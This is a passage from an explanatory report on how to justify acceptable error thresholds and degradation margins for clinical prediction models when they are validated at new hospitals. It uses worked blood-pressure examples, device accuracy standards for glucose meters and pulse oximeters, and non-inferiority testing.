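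A blood pressure model predicts a quantity, which must first be converted to a probability. Suppose the predictions are right on average and the true values scatter normally around each prediction with an SD of 8 mmHg. The probability that the true value is at least 130 is then Φ((prediction − 130)/8), which is 50% when the prediction is 130. If a missed case is four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, doctors should start treating when this probability reaches 20%. That happens at a prediction of about 123 mmHg, even though the cutoff for true blood pressure is 130.

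This invented example shows how a rise in RMSE affects net benefit. The original hospital and a new one each have 1,000 patients, 200 at each of five predicted values: 110, 120, 130, 140 and 150 mmHg. The predictions are right on average at both hospitals, but the scatter around them, and therefore the RMSE, is 8 mmHg at the original hospital and 12 mmHg at the new one. Half the patients at each hospital truly need treatment.

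With a threshold probability of 20%, doctors treat the 600 patients with predictions of 130 or more. At the original hospital 478 of them need it and 122 don't, which gives a net benefit of 0.478 − 0.122 × 0.25, or 0.447. At the new hospital the numbers are 450 and 150, and the net benefit is 0.412. Treating everyone would give 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.375, and treating no one gives zero. The same calculation works for other thresholds, if doctors at both hospitals use the original SD of 8 mmHg to turn predictions into probabilities:

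| Threshold probability | Harm of a missed case relative to an unnecessary treatment | Treat everyone | Model, RMSE 8 mmHg | Model, RMSE 12 mmHg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 times | 0.474 | 0.483 | 0.474 |
| 20% | 4 times | 0.375 | 0.447 | 0.412 |
| 50% | Equal | 0 | 0.355 | 0.300 |

A decision curve plots these columns over the range of thresholds that a reasonable doctor or patient might choose. The model with the highest line across that range is the one to use.

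The 4 mmHg rise in RMSE would be within a margin of 5 mmHg. But if a missed case is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, the rise leaves the model no better than treating everyone at the new hospital. If a missed case is four times as bad, the model's advantage over treating everyone falls by about half. Multiplying that advantage by (1 − p)/p gives the number of unnecessary treatments avoided, which drops from 29 to 15 per 100 patients. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the model is still much better than treating everyone or treating no one. RMSE can't distinguish these situations because it doesn't compare the model with the alternatives.

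*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 performance measures for models with a yes-or-no outcome. The few it lists as essential include a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve.

### Why significance tests fit net benefit badly

In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers should not test differences in net benefit for statistical significance. They imagine a model that helps decide which men need a prostate biopsy, validated on 600 men. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.1674, compared with 0.1574 for giving every man a biopsy. The difference has a p-value of 0.058, but it is equivalent to sparing 9 in every 100 men a biopsy without missing any more cancers.

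Getting a significant result reliably would take four or five times as many men. At a threshold of 5%, even 250,000 would not be enough. Meanwhile, a doctor has to decide what to do for the next patient, and the option with the highest expected benefit is the best available choice even if the evidence for it is weak. On this view, the size of the uncertainty should guide whether to collect more data, not whether to use the model today.

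This is persuasive when a hospital must choose now and the calculation includes everything that matters. The second condition is harder to meet, because installing a model takes money and staff time, which net benefit leaves out unless someone adds them. In their 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues accept that a very small improvement may not justify the trouble of collecting the model's inputs, especially if one of them requires an invasive test.

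### Glucose meters and insulin doses

Intensive care researchers have carried out all four steps for glucose meters. Nurses use the readings to choose insulin doses, so a meter that reads too high can lead to an overdose and dangerously low blood glucose (hypoglycaemia).

*Glucose Meter Performance Criteria for Tight Glycemic Control Estimated by Simulation Modeling* (Karon, Boyd and Klee, 2010) added simulated errors to 29,920 glucose values from patients at one institution. It used total error limits of 10%, 15% and 20%, and measured how many dosing categories the errors moved the insulin dose. One-category mistakes were common under all three limits. Mistakes of three or more categories, which were the most likely to cause hypoglycaemia, were rare except under the 20% limit. The paper concluded that a 15% limit would probably prevent large mistakes. A 10% limit should also reduce two-category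 mistakes, but it was unclear how much those harm patients.

Van Herpe, De Moor and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling of Effect of Glucose Sensor Errors on Insulin Dosage*, used the records of 149 patients from a trial of a computer program that recommends insulin doses. They added bias and random error to the real glucose readings, reran the program and compared about 15.7 million new recommendations with the originals. They had set boundaries for acceptable and unacceptable changes in dose before the study, partly by consulting medical experts. They used these boundaries to grade each wrong recommendation from inconsequential to acutely life-threatening.

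A sensor's total error here is the size of its bias plus 1.96 times the SD of its random error, both as percentages. For sensors that take occasional readings, the total error had to stay below 15.7% to avoid every acutely life-threatening recommendation. A stricter rule, which allowed at most 0.01% of recommendations to be potentially life-threatening, lowered the limit to 9.1%. For continuous sensors, whose readings the program averaged over ten minutes, the two limits were 17.8% and 14.1%.

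The choice of rule mattered more than the choice of sensor. Total error also ignores the direction of the bias, but readings consistently too high caused most of the acutely life-threatening recommendations with continuous sensors. Readings that are too low lead to cautious doses and high blood glucose, which is harmful but less immediately dangerous.

At step two, the simulation recalculated the dose but did not update the patient's recorded glucose, so an overdose never lowered the next reading. With a real patient, a nurse might notice the mistake from the next reading and correct it, or the same faulty sensor might cause it again.

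### Unequal harms

Blood pressure errors of the same size can also differ in how dangerous they are. *Photoplethysmography-Based Blood Pressure Monitoring Could Improve Patient Outcome during Anesthesia Induction* compares two 20 mmHg overestimates of mean arterial pressure, the average pressure over a heartbeat. Measuring 160 when the true value is 140 may not change much, but measuring 60 when it is 40 can hide an emergency.

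An error grid grades measurement errors by the risk they pose to patients. *Error Grid Analysis for Arterial Pressure Method Comparison Studies* (Saugel, Grothe and Nicklas, 2018) uses grades from 25 specialists in anaesthesia and intensive care. On a form from Universitätsklinikum Hamburg-Eppendorf, *Survey on measurement accuracy of new technologies for measuring blood pressure* (2017), each specialist first divided blood pressure into five ranges according to the treatment needed, from emergency treatment for low pressure, through no action, to emergency treatment for high pressure. They then graded every combination of measured and true range from no risk to dangerous. The resulting grid shows the risk for each pair of measured and true values, so a validation study can report the percentage of readings in each risk zone.

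The same approach would suit prediction models, but a single threshold for "blood pressure" is doubtful because the consequences of errors depend on the setting. In intensive care, the main worry may be a missed episode of low pressure, which can damage organs within hours. In a clinic that screens healthy adults, a false diagnosis of high blood pressure can lead to years of unnecessary tablets, while a missed case can usually be caught at a later visit. A small bias that relabels thousands of people would therefore matter in the clinic. In intensive care, the same bias would be acceptable at normal pressures, but large overestimates at low pressures would not.

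Averaging over such settings doesn't solve the problem. In *The continuous net benefit*, Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2024) imagine two groups of equal size in which a model performs equally well. The best threshold probability is 10% in the first group, where the decision hardly matters, and 11% in the second, where it is a matter of life and death. Giving both groups equal weight would make no sense despite the similar thresholds, because net benefit counts true positives and a true positive is worth far more in the second group. Researchers who want to combine the groups have to estimate how much more.

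### Failure in a small group

A model can also fail for a small group of patients while its average error barely changes. Suppose a model predicts mean arterial pressure with no bias and an SD of error of 6 mmHg, and doctors treat patients whose pressure is below 65 mmHg. At a new hospital, the model performs the same for 95% of patients but overestimates by 10 mmHg on average in the other 5%. The overall mean error is then 0.5 mmHg and the RMSE rises from 6.0 to 6.4 mmHg, which would be acceptable under almost any margin.

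A patient with a true pressure of 60 mmHg needs treatment. The model estimates such a patient's pressure at 65 mmHg or above 20% of the time in the larger group and 80% of the time in the smaller group. If the smaller group consists of patients in shock, the model fails most often for the patients with whom doctors most need its help.

*Continuous interstitial glucose monitoring in diabetic and non-diabetic critically ill patients* provides a milder, real example. When compared with arterial blood, all 160 sensor readings fell in the two safest zones of a standard grid for classifying glucose errors. But the sensor's errors were larger in patients on vasopressors, the drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure.

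The same error can affect groups differently. In the Canadian data, readings 10 mmHg too high more than doubled the apparent rate of hypertension among people aged 20 to 59, from 13.5% to 28.2%, and raised it from 56.7% to 67.0% among those aged 60 to 79. Researchers therefore need to repeat the harm calculation within the groups that matter, and may need a larger sample from any group with few patients.

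### Assumed harms and changing cut-offs

The weakest step is estimating the harm each kind of error causes. Experts' grades record what doctors believe would happen, and doctors disagree. Some harms have better evidence. According to *Hypotension Prediction Index and Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension*, retrospective studies link a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg during surgery with heart attacks, kidney failure and death. But sicker patients are also more likely to have low pressure, so these links may overstate how much harm a missed warning causes.

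Calculating a threshold still requires a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. Van Herpe and colleagues' limit fell from 15.7% to 9.1% for the same patients and the same errors because they changed that judgement. The advantage of the method is that readers can see the assumption and substitute their own. Presenting results for a range of plausible harms, as a decision curve does, shows the uncertainty in that judgement better than a single precise limit.

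Treatment cut-offs also change. With the American cut-off of 130/80 mmHg, readings 5 and 3.5 mmHg too high misclassified about 18% of unmedicated adults whose true pressure was below the cut-off. With the Canadian cut-offs, mostly 140/90, readings 5 mmHg too high misclassified 6.6%. The countries and measurement methods also differed, so the cut-off may not explain the whole gap. But the same error misclassifies more patients when more of them are close to the cut-off. A hospital that adopts a new guideline should redo the calculation even if its model hasn't changed.

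### Doctors who don't follow the model

The calculations above assume that doctors act on every prediction. In practice they may recheck a surprising value, which reduces the harm, though not equally for both kinds of mistake. Foti and colleagues describe a screening rule in which staff repeat a blood pressure reading only if the first is at least 130/80 mmHg. Compared with the full procedure, it wrongly labelled fewer than 2% of people as hypertensive but missed 8.1%. Repeating the measurement could correct a first reading that was too high, but staff never repeated one that was wrongly below the cutoff.

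Doctors may also respond to a warning too late or too strongly. The Hypotension Prediction Index is commercial software that warns of low blood pressure during surgery a few minutes ahead, and its trials have had mixed results. *Intraoperative Hypotension Prediction* reports that in one trial, the shortfall in mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg, averaged over the whole operation, was 0.10 mmHg with the software and 0.44 mmHg without it. Another trial, with 214 patients, found no reduction. *Feasibility of Hypotension Prediction Index-Guided Monitoring for Epidural Labor Analgesia* reports that its researchers suggested a lower alert threshold, to give more warning, and a simpler treatment plan that emphasised prompt action. In a study of 99 patients, *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*, treatment guided by the index helped prevent low pressure, but patients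 spent more time with high pressure, probably because doctors overtreated them.

Simulations of glucose meters have the same difficulty. *Clinical Impact of Blood Glucose Monitoring Accuracy* based its virtual patients on the behaviour of 55 people over one month, and acknowledges that these people may have followed their treatment more closely than most.

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *All models are local* that external validation doesn't establish a model's usefulness, partly because usefulness depends on how each site turns predictions into treatment. Differences in how sites do this can affect net benefit more than prediction error does. In the invented example above, with a threshold of 20%, the rise in RMSE from 8 to 12 mmHg reduced net benefit by 0.035. If doctors at the new hospital followed only a random half of the model's recommendations to treat, and left the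 other patients untreated, net benefit would fall from 0.412 to 0.206, a loss about six times as large.

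## Thresholds from patient reports, natural variation, standards and convention

Calculating harm requires patient data, a simulation and some agreement on how bad each kind of mistake is. Research teams without these usually base their threshold on something else, such as the smallest change that patients notice, the natural variation of the measurement, expert opinion, a standard for another device, or a cut-off from earlier papers. These thresholds set limits on different things, and few of the people who chose them had prediction models in mind.

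### The smallest change that patients notice

The minimal important difference (MID) is the smallest change in an outcome that patients would regard as important. Jaeschke, Singer and Guyatt introduced the idea in 1989. They required that patients perceive the change as beneficial and that it would justify a change in treatment if side effects and cost were not a problem. In questionnaires for people with chronic heart and lung disease, which used a seven-point scale for each question, they put the MID at about half a point per question.

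The usual way to find a MID is the anchor method. Researchers measure the outcome before and after treatment, and also ask patients a plain question (the anchor), such as whether they feel better. Here are ten invented patients who rated their pain from 0 to 100:

| Answer to "How is your pain now?" | Fall in pain score | Average fall |
|---|---|---|
| About the same | 0, 3, 4, 5 | 3 |
| Slightly better | 8, 10, 12, 14 | 11 |
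| Much better | 25, 31 | 28 |

Patients who felt slightly better improved by 8 points more on average than those who felt the same, which gives an MID of 8. Some researchers instead use the average fall in score among the slightly better patients, without subtracting the change in the other group, which gives 11. Others look for the cut-off that best separates the two groups, which here could be anywhere between 5 and 8. All these values come from the same ten patients, and nobody has settled which method is best.

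The result also depends on how the question is worded, how ill the patients were at first, and how well they remember their earlier state. If nearly everyone improves, too few patients remain in the "about the same" group for a comparison.

People usually can't feel their blood pressure, so a patient whose systolic pressure falls from 150 to 140 mmHg can't report whether the change was important. The anchor method therefore can't produce a minimal important difference (MID) for blood pressure, even though such a fall may prevent a stroke years later.

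In 2021, the Blood Pressure Lowering Treatment Trialists' Collaboration pooled 48 trials and found that lowering systolic pressure by 5 mmHg reduced major cardiovascular events by about 10%. This shows that a lasting 5 mmHg fall in patients' actual pressure matters clinically. The result doesn't carry over directly to a 5 mmHg prediction error, because an error doesn't change the patient's pressure and does harm only if it leads to a wrong decision.

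### Half a standard deviation

Distribution methods calculate a threshold from the spread of the scores and don't use the question to patients. The most popular rule sets the MID at half the standard deviation of the outcome. Norman, Sloan and Wyrwich found some evidence for this rule in 2003, when they reviewed 38 studies of health questionnaires and found that most of the MIDs were close to half a standard deviation.

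A related rule uses the standard error of measurement, which is the typical random error in one person's score:

standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between people. With an SD of 20 points and a reliability of 0.75, the standard error of measurement is 10 points, or half the SD. With a reliability of 0.91, it is 6 points. A more reliable questionnaire therefore gives a smaller "important" difference, even for the same patients. This rule is based on what the questionnaire can detect, and patients have no obvious reason to care about exactly that amount.

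Requiring a prediction model's RMSE to be at most half the outcome's standard deviation (SD) is the same as requiring an R-squared of at least 0.75 (1 − 0.5²). Half an SD is a worse choice as a limit on how much the RMSE may rise in new patients. If the outcome SD stays the same, a model that starts with an R-squared below 0.75 can lose all its predictive value before its RMSE rises by that much.

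A threshold of half an SD also depends on how much the patients vary. If systolic pressures have an SD of 10 mmHg at one hospital and 20 mmHg at another, the threshold is 5 mmHg at the first and 10 mmHg at the second. The second hospital would accept errors twice as large, although the variation among its patients doesn't affect how much an error harms any of them.

### From a MID to a limit on RMSE

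Even a well-founded MID can't be used directly as a limit on RMSE or on a rise in RMSE. A MID describes a change in a patient, while RMSE summarises errors across many patients, so the two aren't directly comparable even though they have the same units.

Suppose a model's RMSE rises by 2 mmHg, from 10 to 12 mmHg. Adding an independent random error with a mean of zero and an SD of 6.6 mmHg to every prediction would cause the same rise, because the variances of independent errors add and 144 − 100 = 44, the square of 6.6. If the added errors are normally distributed, 45% of them are larger than 5 mmHg in either direction.

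A 5 mmHg rise in RMSE, from 10 to 15, corresponds to an added error with an SD of 11.2 mmHg, and this error would exceed 5 mmHg in 65% of patients. A research team that took 5 mmHg as the smallest important difference for a patient, and then used it as a margin for RMSE, would accept this rise.

A MID can help when the purpose of the model is to follow changes in the same patient. The question is then whether a change as small as the MID would stand out from the noise. If two predictions have independent random errors with the same SD, their difference has an SD that is √2 times as large. For a change of 5 mmHg to exceed 95% of the differences that noise alone would produce, the SD must satisfy:

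1.96 × √2 × SD ≤ 5

This gives an SD of at most 1.8 mmHg. Errors that are constant for a patient cancel in the subtraction, so the limit applies only to error that varies between predictions for the same patient. This limit is far stricter than any use of 5 mmHg described so far, and few blood pressure models could meet it.

### Natural variation and the Milan consensus

Laboratory scientists have argued for decades about how accurate a blood test needs to be. In 2014, the European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine held a conference in Milan to simplify the answers. The resulting consensus recognises three bases for a performance limit:

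- the effect of measurement error on patients' outcomes, from studies or simulations such as those for glucose meters described earlier
- biological variation, meaning the natural fluctuation of the substance in the body
- the state of the art, meaning the best performance that current methods can achieve

The consensus favors basing thresholds on outcomes or biological variation where the evidence exists. Outcomes suit a test that is central to a particular medical decision, while biological variation suits a test for a substance that the body keeps steady.

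A patient's results fluctuate because of biological variation, so a small measurement error makes little difference. A common rule limits the SD of the random error to half the within-person SD. At that limit, the total SD is √(1 + 0.5²), or about 1.12, times the within-person SD, so the error adds about 12% to the fluctuation a doctor would see with a perfect test.

Bias has a separate limit because it shifts results relative to the normal range, which contains 95% of healthy people. The limit is a quarter of the SD that combines variation within and between people. A bias of that size puts 4.4% of healthy people beyond one end of the range and 1.4% beyond the other, instead of 2.5% at each end.

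Suppose systolic blood pressure varies within a person with an SD of 8 mmHg and between people with an SD of 15 mmHg. The limits are then an SD of 4 mmHg for random error and 0.25 × √(64 + 225), or 4.25 mmHg, for bias. These limits seem sensible for a clinic, and it is useful that they treat bias and random error separately.

The same rule works badly in intensive care. If a patient's blood pressure varies with an SD of 16 mmHg, the permitted random error doubles to 8 mmHg. The rule therefore allows the least accurate predictions for the least stable patients, whose blood pressure doctors most need to know. It was designed for a steady state, whereas doctors want to detect swings in the blood pressure of a patient in shock.

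The rule can also set a limit that is too strict to meet in practice. Blood sodium varies by only about half a per cent within a healthy person, so random error should stay below about a quarter of a per cent, which is hard to achieve with routine analysers. Laboratories then base the limit on the state of the art, meaning what current technology can achieve. The AAMI committee arrived at 5 mmHg in roughly the same way. A limit set like this reflects what machines can do, which may not be good enough for patients.

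### Expert opinion and the DELTA2 guidance

Clinical trials also need a threshold, called the target difference, which is the difference between treatments that the trial should be able to detect. Researchers choose it before recruiting anyone. The DELTA2 guidance, which Jonathan Cook and colleagues published in 2018, recommends a target that is realistic and that at least one key group, such as patients or doctors, considers important.

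Researchers can look for such a difference with the anchor and distribution methods, an economic analysis, a pilot study, a review of earlier evidence, or a survey of experts. In the Delphi method, a formal kind of survey, each expert gives an estimate separately, the organisers send back the average, and the experts revise their answers until they agree. Suppose five doctors say that the smallest important difference in blood pressure is 3, 4, 5, 8 and 15 mmHg. The average is 7 mmHg, but it would be 5 mmHg without the last doctor's estimate. Later rounds will probably bring the answers closer together, but the experts' agreement is not independent evidence for the average because they have all seen it.

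Budgets also affect the choice. For a trial that compares average blood pressure in two groups, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of patients per group is about:

n = 16 × SD² / (target difference)²

With an SD of 17 mmHg, a trial needs about 185 patients per group to detect a target difference of 5 mmHg, and about 740 per group to detect 2.5 mmHg. A team that can afford only 200 per group has a strong reason to decide that differences below 5 mmHg are unimportant. DELTA2 recommends that researchers explain their choice of target, which makes it easier to spot one chosen to fit the sample size. Anyone setting a margin for a prediction model has a similar incentive to make it wide, because the model is then more likely to stay within it.

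Target differences still make poor margins for degradation. A target difference has to be realistic, because a trial designed to detect an impossible benefit is a waste, whereas a margin only has to be tolerable. If models of a certain kind typically lose a lot of accuracy at new hospitals, that is a reason to expect trouble, but it doesn't justify a wider margin. A target difference also compares two group averages, in which individual errors largely cancel.

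### Glucose meters

Standards for other measurements set limits that regulators and manufacturers have to agree on. The 2013 edition of ISO 15197, which covers home glucose meters for people with diabetes, requires at least 95% of readings to be within 15 mg/dL of the laboratory value when glucose is below 100 mg/dL, or within 15% when it is higher. The 2003 edition allowed 20% at higher values.

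If a meter's errors are normally distributed with no bias, having 95% of readings within 15% means the errors have an SD of at most 7.7%. Such a meter would have met the more lenient of the two limits that Van Herpe and colleagues derived for insulin dosing in intensive care (15.7%) but not the stricter one (9.1%). A standard for home use isn't necessarily strict enough for a hospital. The FDA's 2020 guidance therefore requires more of hospital meters, with 95% of readings within 12% across most glucose levels.

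A rule about 95% of readings doesn't limit the errors in the other 5%, so ISO 15197 also requires at least 99% of readings to fall in the two safest zones of an error grid that 100 doctors helped to draw up. This catches most of the large errors that the 95% rule would allow.

The 15 mg/dL limit works least well at low glucose values. A true glucose of 60 mg/dL is low enough to need treatment, but a meter within the limit could show 75 mg/dL, which looks safe.

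### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen saturation of arterial blood by shining light through a finger. The accuracy standard for these devices is the closest official parallel to a limit on a model's RMSE, because regulators also use RMSE, under the name accuracy root mean square. They calculate it over all pairs of device and blood-sample readings, in percentage points of saturation.

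The 2017 ISO standard allowed an RMSE of up to 4 points, and FDA guidance from 2013 allowed up to 3. FDA's draft *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (January 2025) keeps the 3-point limit but requires the upper end of the 95% confidence interval to be below it, in a study with at least 150 healthy volunteers and 3,000 paired readings. The FDA still listed it as a draft in April 2026.

The international standard has also changed. Its third edition, ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), lowers the maximum RMSE and requires a larger and more diverse group of participants. The draft, ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2024), includes a graph of the chance that a device's observed RMSE is 3.0 points or less, which suggests that the committee was considering a maximum of 3 points. The published edition's introduction describes the requirements as "achievable within the limits of existing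 technology", so the new maximum is another state-of-the-art limit.

A device with an RMSE of 3 points is not very precise. If it is unbiased and its errors are normally distributed, about a third of readings are off by more than 3 points and about 5% by more than 6. A patient with a reading of 94%, which may be reassuring, could have a true saturation of 88%.

RMSE also hides differences between groups of patients. These differences have become the main complaint about oximeters, many of which read too high in people with dark skin. Suppose a device's errors have an SD of 2.5 points in two groups of patients, with no bias in the first and a bias of +1 point in the second. Its RMSE is 2.5 points in the first group and 2.7 in the second, so it meets a 3-point limit in both. But for a patient with a true saturation of 92%, the chance of a reading above 94% is 21% in the first group and 34%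 in the second.

Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, found a similar pattern when they tested five fingertip oximeters on 903 patients from 24 English intensive care units. The National Health Service had supplied the oximeters for home use during the pandemic. On average, they read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in patients with darker skin than in those with lighter skin. The difference in missed cases was much larger. When true saturation was 92% or lower, 7.6% to 62.2% of readings from patients with darker skin were above 94%, depending on the device, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% of readings from patients with lighter skin. False alarms were less common in patients with darker skin, as expected when readings are too high.

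The FDA draft therefore limits the difference in bias between groups. Manufacturers would divide volunteers into three groups by skin tone, and the mean errors of any two groups would have to differ by less than 1.5 points at true saturations above 85%, and by less than 3.5 points from 70% to 85%. The new ISO standard also requires manufacturers to determine how much bias differs with skin pigmentation. A limit on this difference is the closest thing to a margin in any of these standards, because it restricts how much the error may change from one group of patients to another. Developers of prediction models could similarly set one limit on overall error and another on the difference in mean error between hospitals, and test both with a confidence interval.

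But Martin and colleagues found large gaps in missed cases even though the differences they measured were mostly below 1.5 points. The comparison is rough, because most of their patients had high saturations and the bias may be larger at low ones. Still, it suggests that a seemingly small limit on bias can be too high when many patients are close to a treatment threshold.

How many devices pass depends heavily on the rule. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* tested 34 oximeters on groups of 24 people:

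| Rule | Oximeters that passed |
|---|---|
| 2017 ISO standard: RMSE of 4 points or less | 28 of 34 |
| 2013 FDA guidance: RMSE of 3 points or less | 22 of 34 |
| Expected new ISO criteria: RMSE and difference in bias | 21 of 34 |
| Expected new FDA criteria | 1 of 34 |

Sample size was part of the reason 33 devices failed in the last result, since more of them passed with larger groups, so the result doesn't mean that all 33 were bad. For the whole confidence interval to be below 3 points, the observed RMSE must be some distance below 3. If all the readings from one person counted as only one independent reading, a study of 24 people would need an observed RMSE of about 2.3 points or less, while a study of 150 could pass with 2.7.

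Manufacturers objected to the larger studies. According to *Stakeholders* (Al-Faruque, 2025), two industry groups called the figure of 150 participants arbitrary and warned of shortages because laboratories couldn't run so many large tests. They wanted the FDA to follow the ISO standard, which recommends 24. Their complaint that the figure lacks a justification is fair, but with a small study regulators can't tell a device with a true RMSE of 2.5 points from one with 3.

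These limits also apply to healthy volunteers who breathe low-oxygen air in a laboratory. In *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit*, two of the three oximeters tested on critically ill patients did not meet the 2013 FDA guidance. The main problem was large random error, and the estimates of any skin-tone effect were too uncertain to interpret. A device's errors, like a model's, can grow when the patients change, even if the device passed a laboratory test.

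### Kidney function estimates

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly is slow, so they usually estimate it with an equation based on age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. These equations are models that predict a quantity, so the standard for judging them is especially relevant here.

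The usual measure is P30, the percentage of patients whose estimated kidney function is within 30% of the measured value. Kidney specialists commonly aim for 90%. The 2009 CKD-EPI equation, which became the most widely used, reached about 84% when its developers validated it. If the percentage errors are unbiased and normally distributed, a P30 of 90% corresponds to an SD of about 18%.

P30 is easy to explain, and a few extreme errors can't dominate it. But 30% is a wide margin. For a patient with a measured GFR of 60, any estimate from 42 to 78 counts as accurate. Doctors diagnose and stage kidney disease partly with cut-offs at 60 and 45, so an estimate of 42 would suggest moderate to severe loss of function, while 78 would suggest only mild loss. P30 also treats an error of 31% the same as one of 80%.

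This limit is reasonable for a quantity that ranges from 10 to 120, but it is far too wide for systolic blood pressure, which rarely falls below half its usual value. A model that predicts 120 mmHg for everyone would be within 30% of the true value for every patient whose systolic pressure is between 93 and 171 mmHg.

### The same errors under different standards

A model's errors can meet one kind of limit and fail another. Suppose 96 of 100 oxygen readings are exactly right and the other four are off by 20 points. The device satisfies a rule that 95% of readings must be within a few points, but its RMSE is √(0.04 × 400), or 4 points, so it fails a 3-point limit. If every reading were instead 2.9 points too high, the device would pass the RMSE limit, although it would make every patient look healthier than they are.

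All the rules for these three measurements are acceptance limits, except those on differences in bias between skin-tone groups, which appear in both the FDA draft and the new ISO standard. None of them sets how much worse a device or equation may perform when it moves to a new hospital. A research team that uses one as a margin has to justify that choice itself, as with the 5 mmHg limit for blood pressure.

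### Cut-offs for a fall in AUC

Many papers on models that predict events use conventional thresholds for degradation, describing a fall of about 0.05 in the AUC as modest and a fall of 0.10 or more as substantial. These round numbers are not based on any calculation of harm. Rockenschaub and colleagues used 0.05 as the threshold in the review of intensive care models described earlier, where about half of the external validations showed a larger fall. In a small validation, chance alone can produce a change of almost 0.05.

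Labels for AUC levels are just as loose. Cruz Oliveira, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models for adverse events from prostate cancer curative radiotherapy*, reviewed 107 models and called an AUC of 0.80 or more excellent, 0.70 to 0.80 good, 0.60 to 0.70 moderate and 0.50 to 0.60 poor, but elsewhere they used "at least moderate" to mean 0.70 or more. Under these labels, a fall from 0.81 to 0.79 lowers a model's grade, but a larger fall from 0.79 to 0.71 does not. Of the 19 models with an excellent AUC in their development data, only one had any assessment of calibration.

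A fall of 0.10 also means different things for strong and weak models, because an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Some reviews therefore report the loss as a percentage of the distance above 0.5:

percentage change = (new AUC − original AUC) / (original AUC − 0.5) × 100

Retel Helmrich, Mikolić and colleagues (2022), in *Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model*, give the example of a fall from 0.70 to 0.60, which is a 50% loss. The table compares it with three others:

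| Original and new AUC | Fall | Loss above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.80 | 0.10 | 25% |
| 0.70 and 0.60 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 0.90 and 0.85 | 0.05 | 12.5% |
| 0.60 and 0.55 | 0.05 | 50% |

The percentage is a better guide to how much of a model's ability to rank patients remains. Like a percentage drop in R-squared, though, it is unstable for weak models. A model that goes from 0.55 to 0.50 has lost 100% of that ability, although the fall is only 0.05 and might be due to chance.

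### What large reviews found

*Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work* has the largest collection of results. It looked for external validations of 1,382 cardiovascular models in a registry at Tufts Medical Center and found 2,030, but 58% of the models had none. The median fall in the part of the AUC above 0.5 was 11.1%, and in a quarter of the validations it was 32.4% or more. For a model with an original AUC of 0.76, these are falls of about 0.03 and 0.08. The median fall would therefore count as modest under the usual convention.

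Losses were larger when the new patients differed more from the original ones. The median loss was 3.7% for closely related groups, 9.0% for related groups and 17.2% for distantly related groups.

The researchers also ran 158 validations of their own on clinical trial data and got much worse results, with a median loss of 30% in related groups and 55% in distantly related ones. Part of this loss came from case mix, since trials often recruit fairly similar patients. Measured against a benchmark that allowed for the new case mix, the median losses were 11% and 33%. Applying a cut-off to the raw loss would have meant treating all of it as a fault in the models.

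Other results from the same validations are a stronger argument against relying on AUC. The average calibration error was about half the average risk, and it was no smaller in related groups than in distantly related ones, even though AUC fell less in the related groups. The researchers also calculated net benefit at treatment thresholds of half the average risk, the average risk and twice the average risk. The model was harmless or beneficial at all three thresholds in only 17% of 132 evaluations. A hospital that checked only for a small fall in AUC could easily have adopted a model that made its decisions worse.

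Retel Helmrich and colleagues applied the percentage measure to 245 validations of 18 models that predict recovery after brain injury. They also graded each model's risk of bias from problems in its development, such as small samples and poor handling of missing data. Models with a high risk of bias had a median loss of 18%, while those with a low risk had a median gain of 8%. The gain may simply reflect a wider case mix at the new hospitals.

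The low-risk group had only four models from two studies, and two thirds of all validations were in patients who differed substantially from the original ones. But the cardiovascular review found a similar contrast, with median losses of 0.9% for models with a low risk of bias and 12% for those with a high risk. How carefully researchers built a model may be a better guide to its likely degradation than any conventional cut-off, although it can't show how much degradation is acceptable. There are no widely accepted criteria for declaring a model validated, according to the cardiovascular review.

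The table sets out the sources of thresholds covered here:

| Source | Example | Quantity limited | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient reports | Half a point per question on a seven-point scale | Change in a patient's own score | Patients can't feel most changes in blood pressure |
| Distribution rules | Half the outcome SD | Change relative to the spread of the group | Looser when patients differ more from one another |
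| Biological variation | Random error of at most half the within-person SD | SD of error, with a separate limit on mean error | Looser for unstable patients |
| State of the art | AAMI limit of 5 mmHg | Mean error of a device | Reflects what is achievable, which may not be safe |
| Expert opinion | Target difference in a trial | Difference between group averages | Experts and budgets can push it up or down |
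| Glucose meter standard | 95% of readings within 15% at 100 mg/dL or above | Share of large errors | Can miss dangerous errors at low glucose |
| Pulse oximeter guidance | RMSE below 3 points | Overall size of errors | Hides bias in particular groups |
| Kidney function convention | 90% of estimates within 30% | Share of large errors | The band spans several stages of disease |
| Conventional AUC cut-offs | Fall of 0.05 or 0.10 | Change in ranking of patients | Ignores calibration and harm |
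| Percentage loss above 0.5 | 50% loss from 0.70 to 0.60 | Share of ranking ability lost | Unstable for weak models |

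## Testing a drop against a chosen margin

A hospital that has chosen a margin still has to find out whether the true rise in error is smaller than that margin. A significance test with a null hypothesis of no difference can't show this, though researchers often use it for that purpose. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or claimed equivalence. In 59 of them, researchers claimed equivalence because the difference was not significant.

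### Non-inferiority and equivalence tests

A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the new result is unacceptably worse, and requires strong evidence to reject it. Medical researchers use it when a new treatment is cheaper or safer than the standard one and only has to be nearly as effective. For a margin m and a true rise in RMSE of Δ from the original hospital to the new one, the hypotheses are:

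null hypothesis: Δ ≥ m

alternative hypothesis: Δ < m

The test statistic is the distance from the observed rise to the margin, divided by the standard error (SE) of the rise:

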